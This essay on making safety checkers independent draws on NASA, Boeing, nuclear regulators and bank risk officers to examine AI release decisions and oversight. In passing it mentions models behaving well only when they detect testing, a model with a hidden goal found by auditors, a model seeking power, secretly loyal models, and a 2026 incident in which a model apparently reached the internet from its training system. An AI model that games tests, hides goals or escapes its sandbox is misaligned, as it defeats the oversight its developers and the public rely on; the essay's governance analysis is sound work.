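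NASA's reporting lines help explain the silence. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety staff reported to the supervisors responsible for preparing the shuttle to fly. The chief engineer at headquarters, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of his time on shuttle safety, and another spent a tenth. Marshall's safety workforce also shrank as flights became more frequent, apparently because NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" and thought routine flights needed less checking.

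A working safety office could have noticed a pattern in the O-rings. On the first nine shuttle flights, NASA found only one problem with the O-rings in the type of joint that failed on Challenger. From the tenth flight to Challenger's last, more than half of the missions had one. The head of quality at NASA's Marshall center later said that the data "just jumps off the page", but nobody had assembled it. The commission suspected that a leak test was causing the problems, because NASA had doubled the test pressure and the test could blow holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings.

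In 1983 NASA stopped requiring project offices to report many flight safety problems to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston. The director of safety there submitted the change himself, and later said the old rules were unproductive once the shuttle was operational. That looks more like capture or complacency than intimidation, and the commission's account of the safety programme doesn't describe a safety officer who saw the danger and lost an argument about it. A more independent office would still have needed enough people to analyse the data, and a reason to look for trouble.

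### Programmes that bought their own safety checks

The commission recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created an office in July 1986. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the reform disappointed because the head of the office had no direct authority over the safety staff at NASA's field centres, who still got most of their money from the programmes they were checking. In effect, each programme "bought" safety services from a centre, and a programme short of money could buy less.

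Other reviewers had noticed the problem long before. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that NASA lacked an independent and effective safety organisation and recommended central funding, which NASA didn't adopt. In 1999 a team that NASA set up after several close calls also found that the safety staff weren't independent enough. Three years later, a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed to certify a shuttle for flight, which would have let that body stop any launch.

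In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth 16 days later, and all seven astronauts died. During the flight, a group of engineers had asked for pictures of the wing, which might have shown the damage, but managers refused. The board that investigated the accident thought NASA had reversed the burden of proof by making engineers prove that the shuttle was in danger, when it should have required proof that the shuttle was safe. Some of the engineers' analysis also relied on a computer model designed for debris hundreds of times smaller, and no safety officer questioned its use.

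One official at NASA's Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety at critical points. Before each launch, he organised a supposedly independent review that covered his own activities. NASA had also granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 items it listed as able to destroy the shuttle and kill its crew if they failed. More than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. An AI company could similarly keep strict safety thresholds but grant exceptions so often that the thresholds no longer affected its decisions.

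The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also looked at organisations with better safety records. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years, and its leaders encourage dissent and expect managers to examine a proposal harder if nobody disagrees with it. Launches checked by the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Military and commercial rockets also differ in design, budget and customers, so we can't tell from this comparison how many failures the checking prevented.

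### The independent technical authority

In the Navy's programmes, the people who controlled the technical requirements were separate from the managers concerned with cost and schedule. The board recommended a similar arrangement for the shuttle. An independent technical authority would have complete control over requirements and waivers, and a separate safety organisation would have authority over safety staff at every level. Programme managers could then request exceptions but not grant them. Sean O'Keefe, NASA's administrator, called the technical authority one of the board's most difficult organisational recommendations, according to SpaceNews.

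NASA first issued "warrants" to individual senior engineers with expertise in a particular system or field. Their pay for this work came from a central pool, they didn't report to programme managers, and they had equal authority with those managers on questions of human safety. Headquarters settled disagreements. After about a year a new administrator, Michael Griffin, ended the warrants and gave the authority to the existing engineering departments, whose chain of command ran through the directors of the field centres. Engineers closer to the work now made the judgements, but they had to do so alongside their ordinary duties.

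Griffin also divided the certification of each flight. The technical authority certified that the requirements were good enough, the programme manager certified that he had met them, and the safety staff certified that he had complied. This division is a useful model for AI companies, where the same executives may control all three judgements.

By 2013 NASA paid its technical authorities independently of the programmes, and they approved waivers of the requirements they controlled (NASA, 2013). It had taken the agency more than a decade, and a second disaster, to separate their funding. In 2017 it began an internal review to determine whether the arrangement met the board's intent (NASA, 2018).

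It is hard to tell how much the reform helped. NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times after Columbia without another fatal accident, but at the earlier rate of two shuttles lost in 113 flights, it would have had about a two-in-three chance of doing so without changing anything.

Boeing's Starliner capsule was a more recent test. In June 2024 NASA and Boeing launched it with two astronauts on board, despite discovering a helium leak and a design weakness days earlier. Several thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station. After weeks of debate, NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX craft the following March. Investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in testing, and "leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns", Smithsonian Magazine reported.

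SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced* reports that in February 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, criticised the agency for not putting the flight in its most serious class of mishap. The threshold for that class is $2 million in costs, and he said the flight had exceeded it a hundredfold. A week later he replaced the heads of space operations and of the commercial crew programme. NASA did refuse to risk the crew on the way home, which is an improvement on Columbia. But its decision to launch, and its reluctance to call the result a serious mishap, suggest that the old pressures remained after the reorganisation.

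### Boeing employees working for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to certify every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees were meant to exercise their judgement for the FAA, but Boeing paid them and decided their pay rises. From 2009, Boeing also selected and managed them, whereas FAA staff had previously supervised them more directly.

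Internal safety checking failed badly on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus and wanted to avoid expensive extra pilot training. The aircraft's MCAS software could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 investigation by the transportation committee of the House of Representatives, cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the employees acting for the FAA who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure. Perhaps more worrying, 29% feared consequences if they reported such pressure. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic. Some of the employees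 acting for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, protects their right to speak to the agency directly, and lets the agency fine companies whose supervisors interfere with them. It also set up a panel of experts to examine safety at companies such as Boeing.

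The panel reported in February 2024, a few weeks after a plug covering an unused door opening had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight. It found that Boeing had reorganised the unit that did the FAA's work, which made interference and retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate, especially through decisions about pay and whom to lay off first. It also found that Boeing's senior leaders and its other staff saw the company's safety culture differently. These findings are moderately good evidence that legal protection changed the organisation, but they don't show that the employees' judgements became more accurate. The accident doesn't settle that either, because it resulted from a mistake in assembling one aircraft, not from the certification of a design.

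For AI companies, the most useful part of the law may be the right to speak to a regulator. Burying a disputed finding is riskier when the chief executive knows that a tester can legally report it outside the company. The panel's findings on pay are just as relevant. If a company promises never to dismiss a tester for bad news but lets the manager whose model she delayed decide her bonus, she can still be punished through her pay, which is more likely than dismissal.

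### Separating nuclear safety from nuclear promotion

Governments have sometimes given one organisation the job of both promoting a technology and making it safe. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged civilian nuclear power and regulated it. In the early 1970s, public hearings on emergency cooling systems revealed that some of the commission's experts had serious doubts about its safety rules. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to another agency.

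This removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but the regulator inherited many of its predecessor's staff and habits. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the presidential commission investigating the accident concluded that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulator, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

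Japan kept the regulation and promotion of nuclear power together for much longer. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between promotional and regulatory posts. An official who made trouble for the power companies could therefore damage a policy her next department was responsible for.

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, and three of them melted down. In 2012 investigators for Japan's parliament called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to flood the site could cause a total loss of power, but the regulator hadn't forced TEPCO to act. Nobody needed to silence the regulators, because they had come to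 share the industry's view of which precautions were reasonable.

In 2012 Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, separate from the economy ministry, and restricted its staff from returning to departments that promote nuclear power. In November 2024 the authority formally refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because of a possible active fault underneath, its first such refusal under the new rules. Refusing one reactor among many is weak evidence that the authority can resist pressure, and critics have accused its staff of working too closely with the economy ministry on plans to run old reactors for longer.

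The American and Japanese reforms suggest that a safety body should be separate from the people who promote the technology, which is a problem for any AI institute inside a ministry for economic growth. Neither reform protects a regulator from the head of government. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress had created 50 years earlier partly to make nuclear regulation independent.

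### Risk officers at banks

Disaster investigations examine organisations that failed, so they can't show how many similar organisations lacked independent checkers but avoided disaster. Studies of banks can compare many firms. Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) rated just over 70 large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk departments. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was among its best-paid executives, earned a lot relative to the chief executive, and reported to an active, experienced board risk committee.

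Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. They also had lower "tail risk", measured by how far a bank's share price fell on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had significantly better share returns and returns on equity during the crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. They still lost money on average, but less than the other banks. Standard signs of good governance, such as having more independent directors, didn't help and sometimes went with worse results. A board can be independent of the chief executive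 and still want more risk, particularly if shareholders have been rewarding risk-taking.

But banks choose their own risk officers, so these results are hard to interpret. Suppose half of all banks have cautious boards and lose 10% in a crisis, while the other half have bold boards and lose 30%, whatever their risk officers do. If 80% of the cautious boards and 20% of the bold ones appoint a powerful risk officer, banks with powerful officers will lose 14% on average and the others 26%. The officers will appear to have reduced losses by 12 percentage points, even though they prevented none.

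Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between banks, such as a long tradition of caution. But a bank might still become more cautious and strengthen its risk department in the same year. Both studies also measure harm mainly to the bank and its shareholders. A risk officer who prevents such harm saves her own bank money, whereas an AI tester may have to cost her employer money to protect people outside the organisation.

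### Three lines

Banks and many other large companies organise their checkers using what auditors call the three lines model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes applying it to AI companies. The table shows how it could work.

| Line | At a bank | At an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| First | Lenders and traders take risks and are responsible for managing them | Researchers and engineers train models and build safeguards |
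| Second | The risk department advises and challenges the lenders and traders | The safety team tests models and challenges the developers |
| Third | Internal auditors tell the board whether the risk controls work | Internal auditors tell the board whether the tests and safeguards can be trusted |

Under this arrangement, the safety team can work closely with developers and report to management because the auditors do neither. For instance, the team might tell the board that a model is very unlikely to help an amateur make a biological weapon. The auditors might then tell the board that the team had only three days for its tests and never tried the model with the tools that customers will use. The auditors would only need to tell the board how far to rely on the team's answer, without judging how dangerous the model is.

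Schuett argues that boards particularly need help from internal auditors because outside directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. He mentions OpenAI's board in 2023, some of whose members reportedly thought that Sam Altman had withheld important information, but adds that it is hard to know whether internal auditors would have changed anything.

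Auditors could also look for weaknesses in the safety tests. A company may never have tested for a particular danger, or the people who built a model may interpret the test results too generously. A model might also behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested. Schuett suggests that auditors could question how the company chooses its tests, attend the meetings where staff discuss the results, and challenge biased interpretations. They could also check whether the company has followed its safety framework.

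He also suggests that auditors could receive complaints from whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer finds signs that a model is trying to gain power, and the head of research threatens to dismiss her if she objects to its release. She could take the evidence to the auditors, who could pass it to the board without making dangerous technical details public.

### Friction, capture and a shortage of auditors

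Internal audit would slow companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that delayed the model by further weeks or months. He thinks such delays are good for society and perhaps for the company, since a rushed release can be expensive. His view is reasonable if the auditors find real flaws, but they can also waste engineers' time on paperwork, and too many uncoordinated reports can leave a board with "assurance fatigue".

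Senior managers can find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Schuett calls staying independent a constant challenge and recommends outside checks as a complement, although an outside firm that depends on the company for its fees can also lose its independence. Having auditors report to the board does little to protect their independence if the chief executive controls the board. At the very least, the directors rather than the executives should appoint the head of audit, set her pay and approve any dismissal.

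The results also depend on the auditors' skill. Schuett could find few people with expertise in both AI and internal audit, and he suggests teaching auditors about AI and teaching AI governance specialists to audit. NASA, for example, already had the O-ring data but needed someone who would recognise the pattern in them.

The three lines model has a mixed record even where skilled auditors are common. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, but well-run companies may be more likely to invest in good auditors. Large banks had internal auditors before 2008, and many still needed rescuing. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards wrote that the model had promoted a "misplaced sense of security". The commission thought that responsibilities had become blurred and that risk officers and auditors lacked the status to challenge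 the people making money. An AI company could make the same mistake by appointing a junior audit team and then treating its approval as proof that nothing is wrong.

### How to build an audit function

None of the leading AI developers seemed to have an internal audit function when Schuett wrote. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, by Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), sets out the practical choices involved in creating one. It was partly a response to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which each company should make someone responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that the company manages serious risks adequately. Companies can choose who does this work.

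The first decision is what to audit. Auditors can examine the models, for example by checking whether tests for dangerous capabilities are accurate. They can instead examine the surrounding systems, such as security, monitoring and emergency procedures, or governance, including who may approve a release and whether anyone can override a safety rule. Gomez and colleagues judge that auditing models gives the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but it costs the most, disrupts releases and produces findings that quickly go out of date. Audits of systems and governance are cheaper, and their findings stay valid longer.

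A new audit team should probably begin with systems and governance, because safety teams and outside evaluators already test models. At OpenAI, for example, an auditor who had tried to reach the internet from inside the training system might have found the configuration fault before the model did in the incident of September 20, 2026.

Companies must also choose who does the auditing. Their own employees know the systems better, and using them exposes fewer secrets, but outsiders may be more independent. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists when she needs them. This seems sensible if she can choose the specialists herself, because letting executives choose them would restore some of the influence that her reporting line was supposed to remove.

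Annual audits would often be too infrequent. The paper cites an estimate that major model releases occur about every 110 days, so a company could release three models between audits. The company could audit governance once a year, check security more often, and order a quick review after an incident or a sudden jump in capability. Continuous auditing would catch problems sooner but take more of the safety team's time.

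The most difficult choice is how much access to give an auditor. An auditor who reads only policies can check whether the company has the right rules, but to find out whether people follow them, she needs interviews, incident records, test results and sometimes the code. Each extra person with that access increases the risk of a leak or theft, so the paper considers different levels of access, secure rooms for the most sensitive material, and permissions that expire. If executives refuse an auditor's request on security grounds, she should be able to tell the board exactly what she asked for and which of her conclusions are weaker without it.

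## How much insulation, given how accountable the decision-makers are

An auditor who tells the board about a weak safety test achieves little if the directors lose nothing by ignoring her. A safety team therefore needs more insulation from its superiors the less they answer for the harm they may cause. A chief executive who would lose as much from a disaster as its victims has strong reason to listen to bad news, and a safety officer he can't overrule might only add her own mistakes. If he would lose little, her independence may be worth having despite those mistakes.

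Decision-makers can be accountable to someone without being accountable for the harm they cause. A founder may answer to investors who want a faster release, and a minister to voters who judge him on jobs and prices. Neither is accountable for the danger a model poses to strangers unless somebody can discover the danger, connect it to the decision, and penalize the person who made it.

### When elections improve decisions

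*The Politician and the Judge*, by Maskin and Tirole, models when the public gains from being able to vote an official out. The official chooses between two options in each of two periods. The public favours one option, which is probably right, but only the official knows for certain. She may share the public's aims or want the opposite, and she also enjoys being in office. A "politician" faces an election between the two decisions, while a "judge" keeps her job whatever she decides.

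Suppose that there are two decisions to make, that the public's favourite option is right 60% of the time, and that 70% of officials share the public's aims. If the public decides for itself, it gets 1.2 decisions right on average. A judge gets 1.4 right. A politician who cares more about keeping her job than about getting her way chooses the public's favourite in the first decision, whatever she knows, and averages 1.3, which is worse than the judge. If she cares more about getting her way, she chooses what she wants, the public learns something about her aims from that choice, and the average rises to 1.44.

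These figures assume that the public learns nothing about the first decision before the election. If voters are likely to find out whether the official was right, even one with the wrong aims has a reason to choose correctly the first time, and the average rises to 1.7. This happens only if she values her job enough and voters are likely enough to learn the truth. If keeping her job is worth twice as much to her as getting her way once, the chance that voters find out must be greater than 50%.

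Voters may not have the information to judge decisions about AI, because they can learn little about a rare danger from a good record. Maskin and Tirole conclude that unaccountable officials do best when the public knows little about the question, the facts are expensive to discover, and feedback is slow. The expense matters because a politician who plans to do the popular thing anyway has no reason to pay for research into the right one. Frontier AI meets all three conditions, so voters' power to remove a minister is only weak evidence that he will judge a model well.

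Other results in the paper favour politicians. On a very important decision, an official may care more about her legacy than about the next election, so she panders less, and voters learn more about whether to keep her. Maskin and Tirole would therefore give the most important decisions to elected officials and allow unaccountable officials less discretion. Releasing a model that might kill thousands of people is both highly technical and highly important, which is another reason to let elected politicians set the acceptable level of risk and protected experts run the tests.

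Elections work less well when the people who benefit from a decision aren't the people it endangers. Maskin and Tirole show that an unelected judge does better than an elected official when the majority's choice is very likely to impose large losses on a minority. If one country's voters benefit from a model that mainly endangers people abroad, their government may give too little weight to the harm even though it is fully accountable to them.

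### Officials with a reputation to build

Unelected officials may also want to impress their profession and future employers. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, by Alesina and Tabellini, assumes that senior bureaucrats want to look able to both groups, while politicians need only do well enough to win the next election. In the model, results depend on ability, effort and luck, and outsiders can't see how much each contributed.

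In Alesina and Tabellini's model, when people differ greatly in their ability to do a job, a good result is strong evidence of ability, so a bureaucrat works harder to get one. A politician works less hard, because her effort is less likely to decide whether she does well enough to be re-elected. Alesina and Tabellini therefore see a reason to assign difficult technical tasks to bureaucrats, even if bureaucrats are no more able than politicians on average.

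But in their formulas, luck weakens the bureaucrat's motive more than the politician's. If the variance due to luck is nine times the variance due to ability, her motive falls by 90% and the politician's by about 68%. When a disaster was unlikely anyway, avoiding it is mostly luck, so a safety officer's professional reputation will do little to motivate her unless her peers can examine her methods, which secrecy often prevents.

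The model's most useful result for AI may be that politicians refuse to delegate tasks that help them stay in power. In one version, a policymaker divides a cake among three voters. A politician can win with less effort by giving half each to two of them and nothing to the third. Before they know who will lose out, the voters would prefer a bureaucrat with instructions to share the cake equally, but the politician won't hand the task over. An AI executive might similarly delegate questions he finds tedious and keep the ones that affect his position.

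*Bureaucrats or politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2008), a sequel, considers officials with several tasks. It favours bureaucrats where short-termism is a problem or vested interests have large stakes, and politicians where society is unsure what it wants and flexibility is valuable. Decisions about AI releases have all of these features. Companies are in a hurry and have billions at stake, but people haven't settled how much risk they will accept in return for better medicine or cheaper software.

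### Buying supplies in Punjab

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2020) describes a procurement experiment in Punjab that tested whether freedom from a superior is worth more when the superior is bad at the job. The experiment involved about 600 officials who bought ordinary supplies, such as paper and printer ink, for government offices. An official normally had to satisfy a government accountant before the government would pay a supplier.

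The researchers randomly gave some officials more autonomy, including a fixed list of the documents that accountants could demand and some cash they could spend without prior approval. They offered others bonuses for buying at good prices. Officials with more autonomy paid about 9% less for goods of the same quality. The saving was larger where the accountant tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses lowered prices only where the accountant didn't cause such delays, presumably because an official can't respond to a bonus if someone else controls the purchase.

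VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the research, recommends giving officials more autonomy and rigorously auditing their purchases afterward, but warns that autonomy might eventually attract dishonest officials. The equivalent for an AI company would be to let the safety team run tests and report results without asking permission, and then have someone check a sample of its work.

The Punjab experiment is good evidence of cause and effect because officials were given autonomy at random. But the bad superiors in Punjab were slow, while the danger at an AI company is a superior who moves too fast. It is also much easier to check afterwards whether an official overpaid for paper than whether a tester underestimated a risk.

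### A release decision in numbers

Suppose releasing any AI model brings benefits worth 10. Half of all models have an expected harm of 4, so releasing one brings a net gain of 6. The other half have an expected harm of 20, so releasing one brings a net loss of 10. The best policy is to release the first kind and block the second, which is worth 3 per model on average.

An unaccountable leader counts only 30% of the harm, perhaps because strangers will suffer the rest. He weighs a dangerous model's benefits of 10 against a harm of only 6, so he releases every model, and the average result is −2. An accountable leader, who counts 80% of the harm, sees a harm of 16 from the dangerous model. She blocks it and achieves the full average of 3.

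If a safety officer whom the leader can't overrule makes the decision instead, and she judges harm correctly, she also achieves 3. If she is so worried that she triples every estimate, even the safer models seem to do harm of 12, so she blocks everything and achieves 0. Some overcaution does no damage, since an officer who doubled every estimate would still make the right decisions. Rogoff similarly advised appointing a central banker who worries more about inflation than the public does, but only up to a point.

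Nobody knows in advance which kind of leader or officer they will get. Let *q* be the chance that the leader is accountable and *p* the chance that the officer is overcautious. Leaving the decision to the leader is worth 3*q* − 2(1 − *q*), or 5*q* − 2. Giving it to the officer is worth 3(1 − *p*), which is better when *q* is below 1 − 0.6*p*. If the officer has a 50% chance of being overcautious, insulation is better when the leader has less than a 70% chance of being accountable. If she is certain to be overcautious, insulation is still better when that chance is below 40%, because blocking everything is better than releasing everything.

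The 0.6 compares what the two kinds of mistake cost. An overcautious officer gives up 3 per model, while an unaccountable leader causes a loss of 5. The rule changes if dangerous models are rarer or more harmful:

| Share of models that are dangerous | Harm from a dangerous model | A leader releases it if he counts less than | Insulation wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 20 | 50% of the harm | *q* is below 1 − 0.6*p* |
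| One in ten | 20 | 50% of the harm | *q* is below 1 − 5.4*p* |
| One in ten | 100 | 10% of the harm | *q* is below 1 − 0.6*p* |

In the second row, a 20% chance that the officer is overcautious is enough to make her veto a mistake under any leader, because she would block too many good models to prevent a modest and infrequent harm. In the third row, dangerous models are just as rare but five times as harmful, and insulation is justified again. It is justified under fewer leaders, however, because a leader who counts 30% of the harm would now block the dangerous models himself.

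The example leaves out capture. If there is also a chance *c* that the officer comes to think like the unaccountable leader and releases everything, insulation is better only when *q* is below 1 − *c* − 0.6*p*. Capture weakens the case for insulation more than an equal chance of overcaution does, because in this example a captured officer's mistake is worse than an overcautious officer's.

It also assumes that the officer and the leader know equally well which models are dangerous, and that they can only release a model or block it. In practice they could add safeguards, test for another month or release to a few customers, so an overcautious officer would do less harm. *p* and *q* also aren't independent if the leader chooses the officer, because an unaccountable leader will probably look for someone who agrees with him.

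### One officer under four kinds of leader

The values of *q* in the next table are guesses about four settings. Every row uses the original example and an officer with an even chance of being overcautious, so her veto is always worth 1.5.

| Who would otherwise decide | Guess for *q* | Value if the leader decides |
|---|---|---|
| A founder who controls his company | 0.2 | −1 |
| A company under strict liability and regulation | 0.8 | 2 |
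| A public programme under a legislature and courts | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| A secret programme answering only to a president | 0.1 | −1.5 |

A founder with most of the voting shares can replace directors who oppose him. Customers may leave if a model works badly for them, but they have less reason to leave if it endangers someone else. If the law makes it hard to prove that the company caused a disaster, he may never be held responsible for it. The case for giving the safety team a veto is strong when the decision-maker is this unaccountable.

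Strict liability means a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. In principle, the company then takes all of the harm into account when deciding and has little need for an officer with a veto. But it can't pay more than it has. If its assets are worth 8 on the scale of the example and a model does harm of 100, the company can lose only 8, so releasing the model for a gain of 10 still looks profitable. Liability therefore works better for accidents a company could survive than for catastrophes. Compulsory insurance or a regulator who must approve the release could partly fill the gap.

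Liability can also discourage testing, because a company that expects a court to read its test results may prefer not to run the tests most likely to reveal serious problems. The testers therefore need protection even when the company has strong reasons to avoid harm, because regulators, insurers and courts depend on their results.

In the public programme, the minister has to explain himself to legislators, and judges can stop him from breaking the law. But legislators may have little technical knowledge and may not learn about a mistake until after the next election. On these guesses, the veto and the minister's decision are worth the same, so the democratic objection is enough to reject the veto unless a statute gives the officer that power.

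A secret programme removes most of the ways to hold a president to account. Voters can't punish a decision they don't know about, and few people outside the programme could challenge it in court. The president may still care deeply about doing the right thing, and rivals abroad give him a reason to prevent leaks and accidents. But his critics can't check his judgement, and his own staff may hesitate to question it.

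He might also want something from the model that the public would reject. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* warns about models that someone has secretly trained to favour a particular person or group. It argues that the executive branch has good reasons to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign government, but no incentive to look for loyalty to itself. Every American institution able to evaluate frontier models belongs to that branch. The companies also depend on it for contracts and export licences, so they may try to please it without being told to.

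### Protecting the tests without giving a veto

Maskin and Tirole point out that better measurement of an official's performance helps only if the official is accountable. Publishing a test result is therefore most useful where voters, courts or directors have the power to act on it. A veto is most useful where these groups are weak, because it can work without them.

Suppose that in the public programme, publishing the officer's results raises the chance that the minister behaves accountably from 0.7 to 0.9. His decisions are then worth 2.5 on average, compared with 1.5 if she has a veto. If she is overcautious, he can hear her argument, ask another expert and release the model anyway. Protecting her from punishment for her findings makes sense here, but giving her a veto probably doesn't.

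If publication raises the founder's chance of behaving accountably from 0.2 to 0.5, the value of his decisions rises from −1 to 0.5, which is still worse than the veto. In the secret programme, the team can't publish, and a report that reaches only the president doesn't change his incentives, though it could change his mind if he didn't know about the danger.

Monitors should be harder to punish than the people they report on. Maskin and Tirole tentatively suggest that if elected officials have a reason to pander, an elected monitor would too, and would do little to expose them. This may explain why auditors of government, unlike politicians, usually don't answer to voters. A safety team whose budget rose whenever its reports were popular would have the same reason to pander.

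### Protection that the leader can take back

These arguments, including Maskin and Tirole's, assume that nobody can evade the rules about who decides. That is reasonable for a country with strong courts, but it often fails for the leaders who most need a check, such as a founder who can rewrite his company's charter or a president who can dismiss an official who refuses him.

A founder can choose when to withdraw the protection. He can leave the officer alone while she approves models or blocks unprofitable ones, and overrule her only when she blocks one he badly wants to release. Her record will look excellent until then. If he wants to release every model she blocks, her veto has no effect, even if it has existed on paper for years.

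In the example, the founder's own decisions were worth −1 and the officer's were worth 1.5. A veto that held only some of the time could still be worse than no veto, because it might make outsiders relax. Suppose regulators see the veto and stop watching the company, so that the founder's chance of behaving accountably falls from 0.2 to 0. The veto would then have to hold about 29% of the time to make up for the lost oversight.

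A farsighted founder might want a guarantee he can't withdraw, for the same reason that a company might pay someone to enforce its pledge. He could fund the safety team from an irrevocable trust or sign contracts that make dismissal expensive, but these commitments last only if someone else enforces them.

If courts or regulators are strong enough to protect the safety team, perhaps they should instead hold the leader responsible for the harm, which would often be simpler. But courts, like other outsiders, can check what a company does more easily than how much risk it creates. A court can tell whether a company fired a tester two days after her report, refused her access to a model, or released the model without a legally required signature, and it can do so before anyone gets hurt.

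### Guarantees from courts, legislators and states

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that AI laws should keep working when the people in charge of them are hostile. A rule that depends on the goodwill of the executive branch can disappear at the next election. President Biden's executive order on AI, for instance, required companies to report their safety tests, but President Trump rescinded it in his first week back in office.

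The Asterisk article supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a proposed American law that would protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law. An employee would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if it didn't decide within 180 days. A hostile department could therefore delay a case but not stall it forever, although the article acknowledges that the department might issue a hasty decision to keep the case out of court.

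This would make retaliation more expensive but would do little to stop a release. At the usual pace of releases, the company could release the disputed model and its successor before the employee reached a judge. A court order preserving her job and her access to the evidence during the dispute would help more than compensation several years later.

Legislators could also have their own experts. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or in a similarly protected new body. It would need legal power to test the models the government uses. It would also need deep access to them, since in one experiment auditors who could examine a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and training data found its hidden goal, but auditors who could only ask the model questions didn't.

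An evaluator that answers to Congress would be much harder for a president to silence. But it could still only report its findings, and someone else would have to act on them. In 1990 the same office told NASA to fund its safety staff centrally, and NASA declined. Congress can also stop funding its own experts. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 for independent scientific advice and cut off its funding in 1995.

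Asterisk would spread expertise further by giving technical help to state attorneys general as well as Congress. This help would be based at the Federal Trade Commission, which already works with the states. But the Foundation for American Innovation counts the commission's antitrust powers among the ways the executive branch can put pressure on AI companies. If so, the states would need another source of advice in disputes with the president. Asterisk also accepts that dividing authority can slow down a good administration and that some states will make bad rules.

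Whether several overseers are better than one depends on what they can do. If three bodies can each protect a dismissed tester, and each has an independent 50% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one protects her is 87.5%. If all three depend on the same president, that chance may be little better than 50%. But if each body can block a release, and each has an independent 20% chance of being overcautious, the chance that at least one is overcautious is about 49%. So it makes sense to let many bodies hear a safety team's warning and protect its members, but to give very few the power to block a release.

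### A single government AI project

These problems would arise together if a government took over frontier AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out ways to reduce the dangers of a single American project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. It doesn't argue for or against such a project.

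Her strongest proposal is a board of technical experts with power from Congress to approve or reject important steps, such as training a new model or giving an existing one more permissions. An internal audit team would examine how the project managed its risks. A separate risk monitoring team, with no responsibility for reducing those risks, would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. The project would also have to make a positive case that it was safe to continue. The Columbia investigators likewise thought the burden should be on proving safety.

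Technical staff would report every quarter, after each specified increase in effective computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the threshold for reporting a capability to be well below the threshold for stopping work, so that leaders have time to respond. The reports would go to the project's leadership, the auditors and the risk monitoring team. This would make a report harder to suppress, because the executive officials who receive it would know that others have it too.

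For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, an American intelligence system that in its first year cut the time urgent warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. According to a 1979 description, any government official could write a warning, but only the National Security Agency could send it. An AI project would be safer without such a gatekeeper, at least if the gatekeeper reported to the person whose decision the warning might overturn.

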